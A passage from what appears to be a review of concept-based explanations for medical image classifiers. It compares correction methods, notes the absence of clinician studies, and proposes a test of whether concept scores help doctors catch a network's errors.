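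This approach changes what the network encodes, while RR-ClArC changes how the output responds. An extra curvature task should raise R² for curvature, but it doesn't force the grade to depend on curvature. If pigmentation affects how wide the vessels appear in a segmented map, the adversarial part may remove useful information about width when it removes all information about pigmentation.

Whichever method developers use, they need test images in which the unwanted feature is no longer correlated with the class, such as images from another hospital. A successful correction may lower accuracy on images from the original source, because the network no longer uses a shortcut that works there.

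### Evidence from clinicians

None of these studies measured whether doctors make better decisions when they see concept scores. El Shawi and colleagues wanted to give physicians useful insight into their model, but they tested the model, not its effect on physicians. Mall and colleagues describe their explanation tools as exploratory and not yet validated. They also cite a study in which radiologists preferred reports from an earlier version of the model to those from its competitors, but the radiologists were judging the reports, not concept scores. Kim and colleagues consulted one doctor about their diabetic retinopathy results but didn't test whether the scores changed her diagnoses.

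A proper test would have doctors grade the same kinds of images with the network's grade alone and with the grade plus its concept scores, and would report results separately for images the network graded correctly and incorrectly. Suppose the network is right on 80 of 100 images, and doctors who see only its grade are right 80% of the time, whether or not the network is right. If adding concept scores raised their accuracy to 95% where the network was right but lowered it to 50% where it was wrong, their overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%. But they would catch fewer of the network's mistakes, because the scores had made its wrong answers more convincing.
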